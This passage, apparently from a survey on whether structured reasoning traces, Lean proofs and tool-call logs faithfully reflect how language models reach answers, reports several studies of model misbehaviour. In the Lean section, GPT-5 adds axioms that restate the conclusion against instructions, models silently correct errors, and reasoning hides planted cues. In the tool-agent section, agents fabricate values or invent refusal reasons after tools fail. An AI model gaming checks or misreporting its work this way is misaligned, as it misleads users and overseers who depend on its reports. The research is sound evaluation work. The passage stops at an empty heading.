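The abstract's description of the improvement as substantial fits only Qwen's rubrics and perhaps Llama's code traces, where results varied widely between training runs. In fact-checking, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklists from 72% to 93%, but its strict agreement fell slightly. The gap between the two agreement rates grew from 41 to 64 points. Training made the model better at writing checklists and verdicts that matched, but no more likely to follow an edited checklist.

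Other researchers have trained on edited reasoning more directly. Akter (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, swaps operators in the model's reasoning, such as a plus for a minus, and trains the model so that its answer is sensitive to the change. *LIFT* (2025) replaces a step with a false statement and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. A fall shows that the step had some influence on the answer, but not that the new answer follows from the edited reasoning.

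Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, vary a question and reward a model when its explanation helps a second model predict the first model's new answers. They also have a language model rewrite unfaithful explanations, which they found five times as efficient as training with rewards alone. The training raised the second model's accuracy by 35 points in tests with planted cues, but by only 2 points on ordinary variations of a question.

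*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the group behind *Breaking the Chain*, trained models to write calculations as graphs that a program can run. It also had the models state their own answer, and rewarded them when it equalled the program's result. Averaged over four small models, this raised strict agreement from 21% to 40% on competition maths, from 44% to 48% on generated arithmetic problems and from 49% to 52% on logic puzzles.

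On a fourth dataset, strict agreement was zero for every trained model. Senatorov and colleagues made this dataset by changing the meanings of plus, minus, times and divide in each of a set of well-known school maths problems. The prompt gave the new definitions. When a program ran Qwen3-4B's graphs under these definitions, 44.3% of the results were right. Only 0.2% of the answers the model stated itself were right, but 42.0% matched the answer to the original problem.

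They attribute this to memorized answers, which would be a clear bypass. Another possible explanation is that the model worked through a correct graph with ordinary arithmetic, which would also give the original answer because the altered problems keep the same graphs. This would happen in about 44% of cases, close to the 42% observed. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could edit a graph and check whether the stated answer changes to what ordinary arithmetic gives for the edited graph. If it does, the model is using the graph but misreading its symbols.

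### Edits to free-form reasoning

Most language models write their reasoning in ordinary prose, so no function can compute the answer from it. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested such reasoning on 7,186 problems in seven areas, from maths to law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers inserted this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and had the model continue.

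The paper counts a model as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions. Its original reasoning and answer must be consistent with each other. Its continuation and new answer must be consistent with the inserted argument, unless the model points out what is wrong with that argument. The insertion must also change the conclusion of either its reasoning or its answer. o3 judged what each passage concluded, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators.

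Twelve open reasoning models failed on 49.7% of the problems scored. The best, Qwen3-32B, passed on 73% and the worst, Magistral-Small, on 26%. Most failures occurred because the text after the insertion was incoherent. In a silent correction, for example, the model accepts the flawed argument and then gives the right answer without mentioning the flaw. The average pass rate was 24% for code and 28% for maths, compared with 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that an error in maths must be corrected before the solution can continue, while a legal argument can often proceed in several directions.

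This resembles the result for edited code traces, where a model that can solve the problem directly is less likely to follow a faulty trace. The third condition is questionable, though. A model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer has reasoned openly and well, but it still fails because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed.

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. After training on worked examples, adding reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Strict agreement rose when Senatorov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that also rewarded agreement with the graph, so the choice of reward may matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

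The effect of an edit also depends on which part of the trace is changed. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a task in which it moves files and must leave locked ones alone. With its own reasoning, the model never moved the locked file in 114 test cases. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for a case in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of them. When they edited only the statements about which files were locked, just one decision changed. The model's decisions seem to have depended on the plan in its reasoning and very little on the facts meant to support that plan.

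*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found something similar in question answering. For two Qwen models, the last line of the reasoning helped almost as much as the whole text. When the researchers replaced the right answer in the reasoning with a wrong one, four Qwen models gave the wrong answer in 28% to 42% of cases, even though they also had the full evidence. Copying a conclusion seems easier for a model than working out a new one from edited premises, which would also explain why models did so well when they only had to copy a rubric into a tool call.

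*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's response to an edit still doesn't prove that its original trace was faithful. The model may have reached its original answer before it wrote any reasoning, yet use an inserted conclusion because it can't overlook it. It may also leave the edit's influence out of its explanation. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted extreme hints in models' reasoning and asked the models to explain their changed answers. Over 90% of the explanations didn't mention the planted text.

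### Which systems the edits can reach

Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode to compare it with the other models. A model that reasons at length before answering might count the ticks more reliably, but it would also have more opportunity to work out the answer from the input. The study doesn't show which effect would be stronger. Its models also date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best current ones. If greater ability makes models more likely to bypass the trace, newer models could follow edited code traces even less often.

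The method also requires a known function from the structure to the answer. A doctor's checklist rarely has one, because two symptoms may matter in combination, which a simple count would miss. If the doctor changes one item and the diagnosis stays the same, the model may have ignored the change, or it may have used the edited checklist and correctly given the same diagnosis because the remaining symptoms were enough.

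To make these edits, an experimenter has to write into the model's own reply. Many companies don't allow this, and some commercial services check that nobody has altered the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the flawed argument in an ordinary message to get around this, the models often treated it as the user's opinion instead of their own reasoning.

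## Language models that translate a problem into Lean for a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs that a computer can verify. Some hybrid systems now use it for problems stated in ordinary language. A language model translates the problem into Lean, a step called formalization, and writes a proof, which Lean checks. The finished Lean file is the trace. A language model that fills in a checklist can still answer without using the checklist, but a proof checker seems to rule this out because it accepts a conclusion only if every step of the proof is valid.

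Earlier systems such as Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM left the deduction to a separate solver. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *CPUNeSy* that these systems and their successors rely on the deduction but never check whether the original text supports the premises.

Suppose a text says that the cat is blue and that anyone blue is nice, and the question is whether the cat is nice. After declaring the cat and the two properties, the model writes:

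```
axiom cat_is_blue : Blue Cat
axiom blue_is_nice : ∀ x, Blue x → Nice x
theorem answer : Nice Cat := blue_is_nice Cat cat_is_blue
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Here the model has turned each premise into an axiom and the question into a theorem. The proof, which follows ":=", applies the rule to the cat. The model answers True if it can prove the theorem, False if it can prove the opposite, and Uncertain if it can prove neither.

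### A valid proof from an invented axiom

Now suppose the text says only that the cat is blue. The right answer is Uncertain, but the model could write:

```
axiom cat_is_blue : Blue Cat
axiom extra : Nice Cat
theorem answer : Nice Cat := extra
```

Lean accepts this file too, because the theorem follows from the axioms. Lean never receives the English text, so it cannot detect that the second axiom has no source there and restates the conclusion.

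Mathematical proofs in Lean can usually rely on only three standard axioms, as those in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) do. A Lean command lists every axiom behind a theorem, so an extra one is easy to spot. In a word problem, however, every premise is an added axiom, and an invented one looks just like the rest. Even a list with no invented axioms doesn't help if the definitions are wrong. The instructions to the model in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) include a warning that a clean proof about the wrong system is worth nothing.

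A mistranslated theorem can be harder to spot than an invented axiom. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum: there is some point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every point y. If the translator swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", the statement becomes "for every y there is some x where the value is at least as high", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements.

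### How Kim and colleagues tested two models

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) investigated whether models exploit this gap. They define formalization gaming as a translation error that makes a proof possible when a faithful translation would not. This definition depends only on the outcome, so they don't have to show that the model intended anything.

The study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, and ran each test three times. In the one-pass design, the model writes the axioms, theorem and proof together. Some runs did not specify an answer. In others, the model had to prove a given answer or report failure, and it attempted each problem once with True as the target and once with False. A third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the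 example of a model reporting failure.

In the two-stage design, the model first writes only the axioms and the theorem. It then receives that file and the original text, and must add a proof without changing anything else.

Kim and colleagues looked for three warning signs: an accepted proof of a wrong answer, proofs of both True and False for the same problem, and a second-stage file that differed from the first. They then used Claude Opus 4.5 to assess whether the translations in the flagged cases were faithful.

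### Few forced proofs in one pass

The one-pass results were reassuring. Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the files. When the models chose the answer themselves, their True and False answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. When they were given a target answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases.

Many of those failures were correct, because the target was often wrong. In FOLIO, about 65% of the conclusions are False or Uncertain, so a faithful prover with True as its target should fail about that often. GPT-5 failed on 65.7% and DeepSeek-R1 on 64.4%. With the hint, GPT-5's failure rate fell only slightly, to 61.7%.

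The judge examined 124 wrong answers and found that 95 of them, or 77%, rested on a faithful translation. This is evidence against gaming, but a valid proof from faithful axioms should not reach a wrong answer unless the problem itself is faulty. Some problems were. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty ones in FOLIO, including some in which James both works and does not work in the lab, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. In other cases, the English may have allowed two readings, or the judge may have missed a mistake. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed. The 77% therefore partly reflects flaws in the test.

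The hint seems to have had some effect. With it, 17 of 49 wrong answers were based on an unfaithful translation, compared with 12 of 75 without it. Kim and colleagues note that these numbers are small, and they found no evidence of systematic gaming.

Checking only wrong answers can miss unfaithful translations, though, because a bad translation can also lead to the right answer, just as a spurious program can. Kim and colleagues also checked a sample of right answers, but acknowledge that they may still have missed some unfaithful translations.

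### Invented axioms in two stages

Accuracy on FOLIO fell from 85% to 70% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 76% for DeepSeek-R1 when the translation was finalized before the proof began. Over three runs, GPT-5 proved True or False 90 times on problems whose answer was Uncertain, compared with 13 times when it translated and proved in one pass.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, despite instructions not to change them. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these attempts because the problems were faulty, then had the judge classify the other 105. In 59 cases, the new axiom was the conclusion itself, as in the second cat example. In 17 it was common knowledge that the text didn't mention, in 13 it had no basis, and in 12 it created a contradiction.

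GPT-5 seems to have added these axioms as a last resort. On 73 of the 88 problems involved, it added an axiom in some runs but not in others. Runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

The design probably encouraged this, because the second stage required a complete proof, included only a successful one as an example, and did not let the model go back to fix a poor translation. The 107 cases are good evidence that a model may invent axioms when it has to deliver a proof, but we can infer little from them about how often this happens in other systems.

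The two-stage design also made these additions easy to find, because a program could compare the two files. In the one-pass design, a model may rewrite its axioms after Lean rejects a draft, and a user who receives only the final file has nothing to compare it with. The judge looked for restated conclusions in the one-pass files and found them in only two of the 29 wrong answers with unfaithful translations.

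DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in the second stage only twice. It made its mistakes in the first stage, when it translated the premises, so both files contained the same error and comparing them did not reveal it.

### Medals in Tokyo and a design by Max

In case 177, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Deriving the conclusion from the premise requires the rule that whoever wins the most medals in a place also wins the most at the event held there.

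DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is identical to the conclusion. It had written in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It correctly answered True. The reading is natural, but it leaves the only inference the problem required out of the Lean file. None of the three warning signals appeared, and the judge also missed the change.

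GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate in its translation and then couldn't complete the proof. It added the conclusion as an axiom instead of adding the missing rule. Lean accepted the resulting proof that the conclusion was True, but GPT-5 answered Uncertain and wrote that the axiom was not legitimate.

GPT-5's answer didn't come from its proof. In this study the model states its answer after the Lean code, and the two don't have to agree. A developer could make the answer depend on the proof by taking it directly from Lean. Here that would have given the correct answer, True, but from a proof that relied on an invented axiom.

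In case 41, the conclusion concerns "a design by Max". Working in one pass, DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores, and that interpretation appears in its reasoning. The reasoning ended with Uncertain, but the model output True. The correct answer was False. The wrong answer triggered a warning, but the judge missed the change from "by" to "adores". A person who compared the Lean file with the text might well have noticed it, since "Adores" appears in the file.

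### Newer models and silent correction

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models newer than GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside four smaller models trained to translate mathematics into Lean. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a language model alter each one to make it false. A faithful translator should turn a false step into a false Lean statement. If a prover can prove that statement, the translator has silently corrected the mistake.

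In one example, a false step involves a number x for which 3ˣ = 5. One of the specialized models declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the premise is impossible and any conclusion follows from it.

All four specialized models often made silent corrections, and on the three harder datasets the model that was best at translating correct steps made the most. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean. The general-purpose models made them much less often. Both results are minimum estimates, because the prover may miss an existing proof and the test cannot detect a false step translated into a different false statement.

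Pressure to produce code that Lean accepts can have the same effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged its handling unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Some of the students' mistakes prevented the Lean code from compiling, so the system corrected them despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. GPT-5 may have invented axioms for a similar reason.

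Much stronger models still correct errors silently. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. This helps a user who wants the theorem proved, but it is misleading if they want to know whether their own proof was right.

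### What a proof leaves out

Even when the translation is perfect, Lean certifies only that the theorem follows from the axioms. The proof doesn't record how the model searched for it or why the model favoured that answer. When Kim and colleagues told a model to prove True, their instruction helped to cause the proof, but the instruction doesn't appear in the Lean file. The order of the file can also mislead. In case 177, the premise comes before the theorem in the file, but DeepSeek-R1 considered how its reading of the premise would affect the theorem before settling on that reading, so the conclusion may have influenced the premise.

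A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that automated proof search looks for any sequence of steps that reaches the goal. In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and relies on a different infinite series. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't certify the paper's argument, though Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the argument is wrong.

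Studies of solver programs give more direct evidence of how models reach their answers. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs that would solve scheduling problems and logic puzzles. The models often worked out a solution in their reasoning first, and some of the programs just printed that solution.

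Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured this in three newer models. In 85% of 2,000 cases, the model did some of the solver's work in its reasoning. Most of the 1,791 programs that ran still computed the answer, but 163 took at least part of it from the reasoning, including 47 that only printed it. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that only printed it gave a correct result, compared with 32% of the 84 that did their own search. When the answer in the reasoning was right, nearly all programs of both kinds were correct, so checking the output could not distinguish them.

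They also forced the answer to come from the program by replacing the names, times and places in scheduling problems with placeholders such as "Person1" and supplying the real values only when the program ran. The amount of solving in the reasoning fell by 97%, and accuracy didn't fall. The program could still state a constraint wrongly. Placeholders wouldn't help much with a problem like the one about the cat, because a model can reason about "Person1" being blue just as easily.

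### Comparing independent translations

If two separate translations of a text agree, that is some evidence that both are faithful. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a language model translate a rule into logic, translate the result back into English, and translate that English into logic again. They then use a solver to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tested this method with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. By a separate automatic measure, the meaning had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in rules that failed the check as in rules that passed.

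A faithful first translation can fail this check if the model makes a mistake when translating it back into English. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an unfaithful translation can also pass. For example, DeepSeek-R1's version of the Tokyo premise would probably translate back into English as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics" and then into the same logic again. Someone would have to compare that sentence with the original to notice that Tokyo was missing.

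Taking a vote among many translations has a similar weakness. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model 30 times to formalize what a short program should do, which was to find the last position where a list decreases, or return −1 if there is none. Five translations were correct, but eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1, so the wrong version won the vote.

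One way to catch translation errors is to have the model formalize each task in two artificial languages that break statements up differently, which makes the model less likely to make the same mistake in both. The system accepts a translation only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this method raised the proportion of accepted translations that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and by 42.9% on another.

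Disagreement between translations of the same problem can also warn of an error. Kim and colleagues found that a sentence beginning "Someone either advertises cleverly" was translated as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled several translations of each problem and measured how much their structure varied. Withholding the few least certain answers cut errors by 14% to 100%, but the best measure of uncertainty differed from task to task.

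### Checking each premise against its source

A more direct remedy is to check each axiom before the solver can use it. In CPUNeSy, a language model proposes facts and rules, and a gate screens them. The gate rejects any fact that uses a term the rules are supposed to derive. If "nice" is such a term, the model cannot add "the cat is nice" as a fact, which blocks the trick in the second cat example.

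The gate works only if someone fixes the vocabulary in advance, but in the study by Kim and colleagues, the model invented its own terms for each problem. The gate can also reject legitimate facts. For example, if a text says that the dog is nice and that anyone blue is nice, the gate would reject the statement that the dog is nice.

The gate also has to check whether the text supports the remaining facts. *HyperLogic* (2026) notes that linking a formula to a sentence doesn't show that the formula is right. In one test on contracts, Li and colleagues therefore had a language model recheck the facts behind each answer. Before this check, the system translated each question twice and kept only the answers on which both attempts agreed. With DeepSeek as the translator, rechecking withheld 63 of the 252 remaining wrong answers, along with 51 correct ones. With Seed as the translator, it withheld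 only 8 of 128 remaining wrong answers, along with 14 correct ones.

The checker can misread a contract in the same way as the translator, so the guarantee covers only what follows from the admitted premises. The checks didn't improve accuracy. On 240 multi-step legal questions, a solver without the extra controls got 98.8% right, and the full system got 97.1% right. The benefit of the checks is that the system withholds some answers it would otherwise have got wrong.

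People can check translations more reliably, but slowly. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 reasoning steps that had already passed a solver's check. The reviewers judged 46 of the translations faithful. Three were stronger than the original sentence, and one changed its meaning by treating a property as an individual.

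## Tool-using agents: what a log of calls shows about the answer

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a company's database. The software around the model runs each call and writes it to a log, which serves as the trace. Because the model doesn't write the log, it cannot insert a call that never happened, as it could insert an invented axiom into a Lean file it writes itself. However, the log covers only what passed between the model and its tools.

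Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent for an account balance. The turn has five steps, and the log records part of each.

| Step | What the log records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to call a tool | That a call took place | Why the model made it |
| Choose the tool | The tool's name | Why the model preferred it to the others |
| Write the arguments | The account number | Where the model got the number |
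| Receive the result | The text that the tool returned | Whether that text is true |
| Write the answer | The reply | Whether the reply depended on the result |

In notation, if q is the question, c the call, z the result and y the answer, then

c = M(q), z = T(c) and y = M(q, c, z),

where M is the language model and T the tool. The log records c, z and y exactly but contains nothing about how M produced c or y. As with knowledge-graph paths, the model still has the question when it answers, so it can bypass the result. A developer can close that route by using the tool's result as the answer, as when code counted the ticks on a rubric, but most agents write their own replies.

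### Why the model called a tool

Some models, including Qwen3, begin every tool call with the same special marker, so the first piece of output shows whether the model has decided to call a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this to study the decision in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The researchers built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. For example, the model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" one. The researchers kept only pairs that showed this contrast.

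A network processes its input in layers, and its internal state at each layer is a list of numbers. Gong and colleagues took the state at layer 24 for each "write" prompt, subtracted the state for the matching "discuss" prompt, and averaged the differences over 300 pairs. They then added this average to the model's state, or subtracted it, on requests they had not used to compute it.

| Test | Calls started by adding | Calls stopped by subtracting |
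|---|---|---|
| Other coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Long telecom conversations with 16 to 43 tools | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests that contain no command | – | 93.1% |

For web search, databases and email, they first rescaled the average to suit each task. Random changes of the same size had no effect on those tasks and switched at most 1.5% of the telecom decisions. The method also worked on six other models, though less well on some. On Granite-3.3-8B, it switched only 43% of the decisions in the new tasks.

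This is good evidence that the decision to call a tool passes through a compact internal state, at least in fairly small open models. It is weaker evidence of why a model made a particular call. To learn that, an investigator has to change the inputs, as with the lender's choice of rule.

Gong and colleagues removed fixed parts of the prompt and measured how the probability of a tool call changed. With a neutral request, the probability averaged 0.85 under the full prompt. It fell almost to zero when they removed the template that shows the model how to format a call. When they kept the template but removed the tool's description and the other instructions, the probability was above 0.99 even for requests to "discuss" something, compared with 0.004 for those requests under the full prompt. A call in the log may therefore result more from a developer's formatting template than from any need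 for information.

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar internal direction in five models. The direction also worked on six tools that were not used to find it, such as translation and weather. In Qwen3-4B, adding it raised the share of questions on which the model called a tool from 7% to 82%, and at least 90% of the calls still went to the tool that suited the task. The decision to call a tool therefore seems partly separate from the choice of which tool to call.

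Without the added direction, the same model almost never searched when asked about obscure subjects, and it answered 29% of those questions correctly. With the direction and a live search engine, it answered 56% correctly. So a log with no calls is poor evidence that a model knew the answer.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal states over two or three requests that needed each tool, then used the difference between two tools' averages to push the model from one tool to the other. Eight models switched to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs. In the main test, the push affected only the first word of the tool's name, so it could not turn a call to get_weather into a call to get_news. Further tests at middle layers suggest the averages also capture part of an earlier choice.

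Wu and colleagues also found that a call was more likely to be wrong when the request was about equally close to two tools' averages. A log could record how close the runner-up was, so that readers could tell when the choice was nearly arbitrary.

### How wording and descriptions shift the choice

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) asked six open models the same questions in five wordings. One question was how many non-hydrogen atoms a molecule contains, and Qwen3-8B had a tool that counts them. Under four wordings, the model called the tool and answered correctly, but under the fifth it counted the atoms itself and got the wrong answer. When the prompt included the tool's report, so that no call was necessary, the model was right under all five.

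On questions about networks of nodes, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool almost every time under one wording of the prompt and less than a third of the time under another. The main cause was a clause asking for the answer alone, which was presumably meant to control the format of the reply but also made the model call tools less often. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the output instructions, the gap between the highest and lowest calling rates fell from 69 percentage points to 9.

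A tool's description also affects how often models call it. In the molecule task, three models called the tools in 50%, 84% and 89% of cases with one description, and in at least 94% with another. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that edits to a tool's description alone made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often. An agent may therefore pick one supplier's search tool over another's because the supplier wrote a more persuasive description, but the log would show the same tool name and arguments if it had picked the tool for another reason.

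### Whether the result changed the answer

The most direct check is to ask the model for its answer just before and just after each call. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToolGate* with Qwen3-VL-30B, which answered multiple-choice questions about images using six tools, including ones that read text, find objects and crop the picture. Across five benchmarks and 15,782 calls, 11.8% of the calls turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 78.3% did neither. The good and bad changes nearly cancel out, leaving about 300 more right answers.

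Liu and colleagues suspected that the agent relies too much on its tools. They had another model check a sample of tool outputs against the images. By this check, the tool was wrong in 309 cases where the agent's answer before the call was right. In 43 of these (13.9%), the answer became wrong after the call. The researchers call this a rough estimate, because two runs of the checking model disagreed on 35% of the sample.

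The figure also needs a comparison. In 11.8% of calls, a wrong answer became right, so at most 88.2% of calls started from a right answer. The 9.9% of calls that did harm are therefore at least 11.2% of those that started from a right answer, counting both correct and incorrect tool outputs. The rate after a wrong output, 13.9%, is not much higher, so the 43 cases are weak evidence that errors in the outputs caused the harm.

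A second experiment is more convincing because Liu and colleagues chose the tool's output themselves. They gave the model photographs that contained a certain object, along with a made-up detector report. With a report that the object was present, the model gave an average probability of 0.99 that it was visible. With a report that the object was absent, the average fell to 0.14. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised that average only to 0.46.

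### When the answer stays the same

If a tool call leaves the model's answer unchanged, the call may have been useless, or its result may have confirmed the answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model would say that a picture shows two armchairs, and a detector then finds two. The answer stays at two, but the detector's result still mattered if the model would have switched to three had the detector found three. It made no difference only if the model would have said two whatever the detector found.

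The before-and-after test can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the result the tool actually returned. The made-up reports suggest that many unchanged answers were confirmations, because the model usually gave up a correct belief when a report contradicted it.

Even so, the agent could have done without most of its calls. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to predict which calls would help and to skip the others. With a version trained on questions from a different source, the average number of calls per question fell from 2.73 to 1.00, and accuracy stayed at about 71%. Some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

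A search result can also become useful later. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. If the agent had been forced to answer at that point, the passage would probably not have improved its answer, but the agent needed the name for its next search, which found the party.

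Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted one document at a time from what a search agent had read, and reran the agent from that point. In 35.7% of more than 23,000 cases, the document did not help a model that saw only the document and the question, but removing it worsened the agent's score. That score combined the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of steps, so many of these documents may have saved the agent a step without affecting its answer. Some of the effects may also be chance, because removing any passage can change how the agent words its next search.

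### When the answer changes

A changed answer doesn't prove that the result changed it, because the model usually writes more reasoning after each call. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, scores a call by

Δ = r(a₂) − r(a₁),

where a₁ and a₂ are the forced answers before and after the call and r is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. The paper points out that Δ combines the effect of the result with the effect of the extra reasoning.

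Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether models' answers depended on what their tools returned. They let six models call tools as usual, but made every tool return "no information". On the molecule questions, the models were 24 to 61 points more accurate with working tools than with these empty ones, so the content of the results mattered. On mathematics problems, where the tools were a calculator and an equation solver, the difference was 3 points or less for five of the models and 10 for the sixth. Most answers that followed a calculator call would probably have been just as good without its results, even though a log of those calls would look like evidence that the answers depended on them.

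The model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide either. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues gave 15 open models hints about a person's preferences, such as their political leaning, and put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's result. Among answers that followed the preference, every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring its answer when the hint came from a tool, by 8 to 77 points. The researchers wrote the tool call into the conversation themselves, so the models had not chosen to look up the preference, which may have affected how they treated it.

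### Whether the answer reports what the tool returned

This is the easiest of the three questions to check, because the log contains both the tool's result and the model's reply. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,024 cases. Each case asks for an exact value, such as a bank balance, from a fictional internal system. The model must call a tool, which never returns a usable value. The main analysis covers 688 cases in which the tool was supposed to be able to supply the value.

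The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to base its answer on the tool's value. A larger Gemini model judged each reply, counting it as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's result could not support or refused for an invented reason, such as a privacy policy. Overall, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, but the rate depended almost entirely on how the tool failed.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
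|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable data | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

Each type of failure has only 86 cases, so 45.3% means 39 replies. The benchmark also defines dishonesty broadly. If the tool returns "#Zx!!" and the model replies that the balance is #Zx!!, this counts as a fabrication. That is a bad answer, but it matches the log. Comparing the reply with the log would expose an invented balance of $4,182.30 but not a repeated corrupted value, and the rates in the table combine the two.

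When Sethi and colleagues then told the model to begin each reply by stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, the rate of dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every case in the benchmark is a failed retrieval, so the result doesn't show whether the instruction would also make a model reject good values. The judge came from the same family as the model it judged, and the researchers checked its verdicts against a person's on only 30 replies. Three other models also fabricated more often when the prompt told them to rely on the tool's value. Newer models may handle damaged values better.

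A smaller test from November 2026 seems to contradict these results. Shanto and Ramanan (2026), in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, built an agent that lets people request and check cryptographic proofs about clinical data. They tested three main models on 75 queries under five set-ups. When the agent had called a tool, 100% of its replies matched the tools' outputs, except for one model in one set-up, where 99.7% did.

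The difference in study design explains most of this. The tools in the November test returned explicit errors, such as "not found", and Shanto and Ramanan did not test damaged values marked as successful. Both studies therefore found that models report a failure when the tool signals it. Only the September study tested failures that the model had to notice itself.

The November test also shows that a reply can match a tool's result and still be wrong. To check on a proof, the agent had to specify the proof's type. The models often left this out, and the software filled in a default, which sent the request to the wrong server. That server correctly replied that it had no such job. In 252 cases the agent then gave up and answered the user, and in 102 of these it said that the job did not exist, although it did exist on another server. The system still labelled all 252 replies as backed by the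 prover, because the label showed only that a tool had run.

A log would expose this error if it kept both the arguments the model wrote and the arguments the software sent. Shanto and Ramanan traced the problem to the default by recording both. When they had the software look up the correct type instead, these errors disappeared.

They also found seven replies that reported an action although the agent had called no tool. In five of them, Llama 3 8B said it had downloaded a proof. The match rate excludes these replies because there was no result to compare them with, but anyone who checked the log would see that the download was missing.

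### What a log would need to support a causal claim

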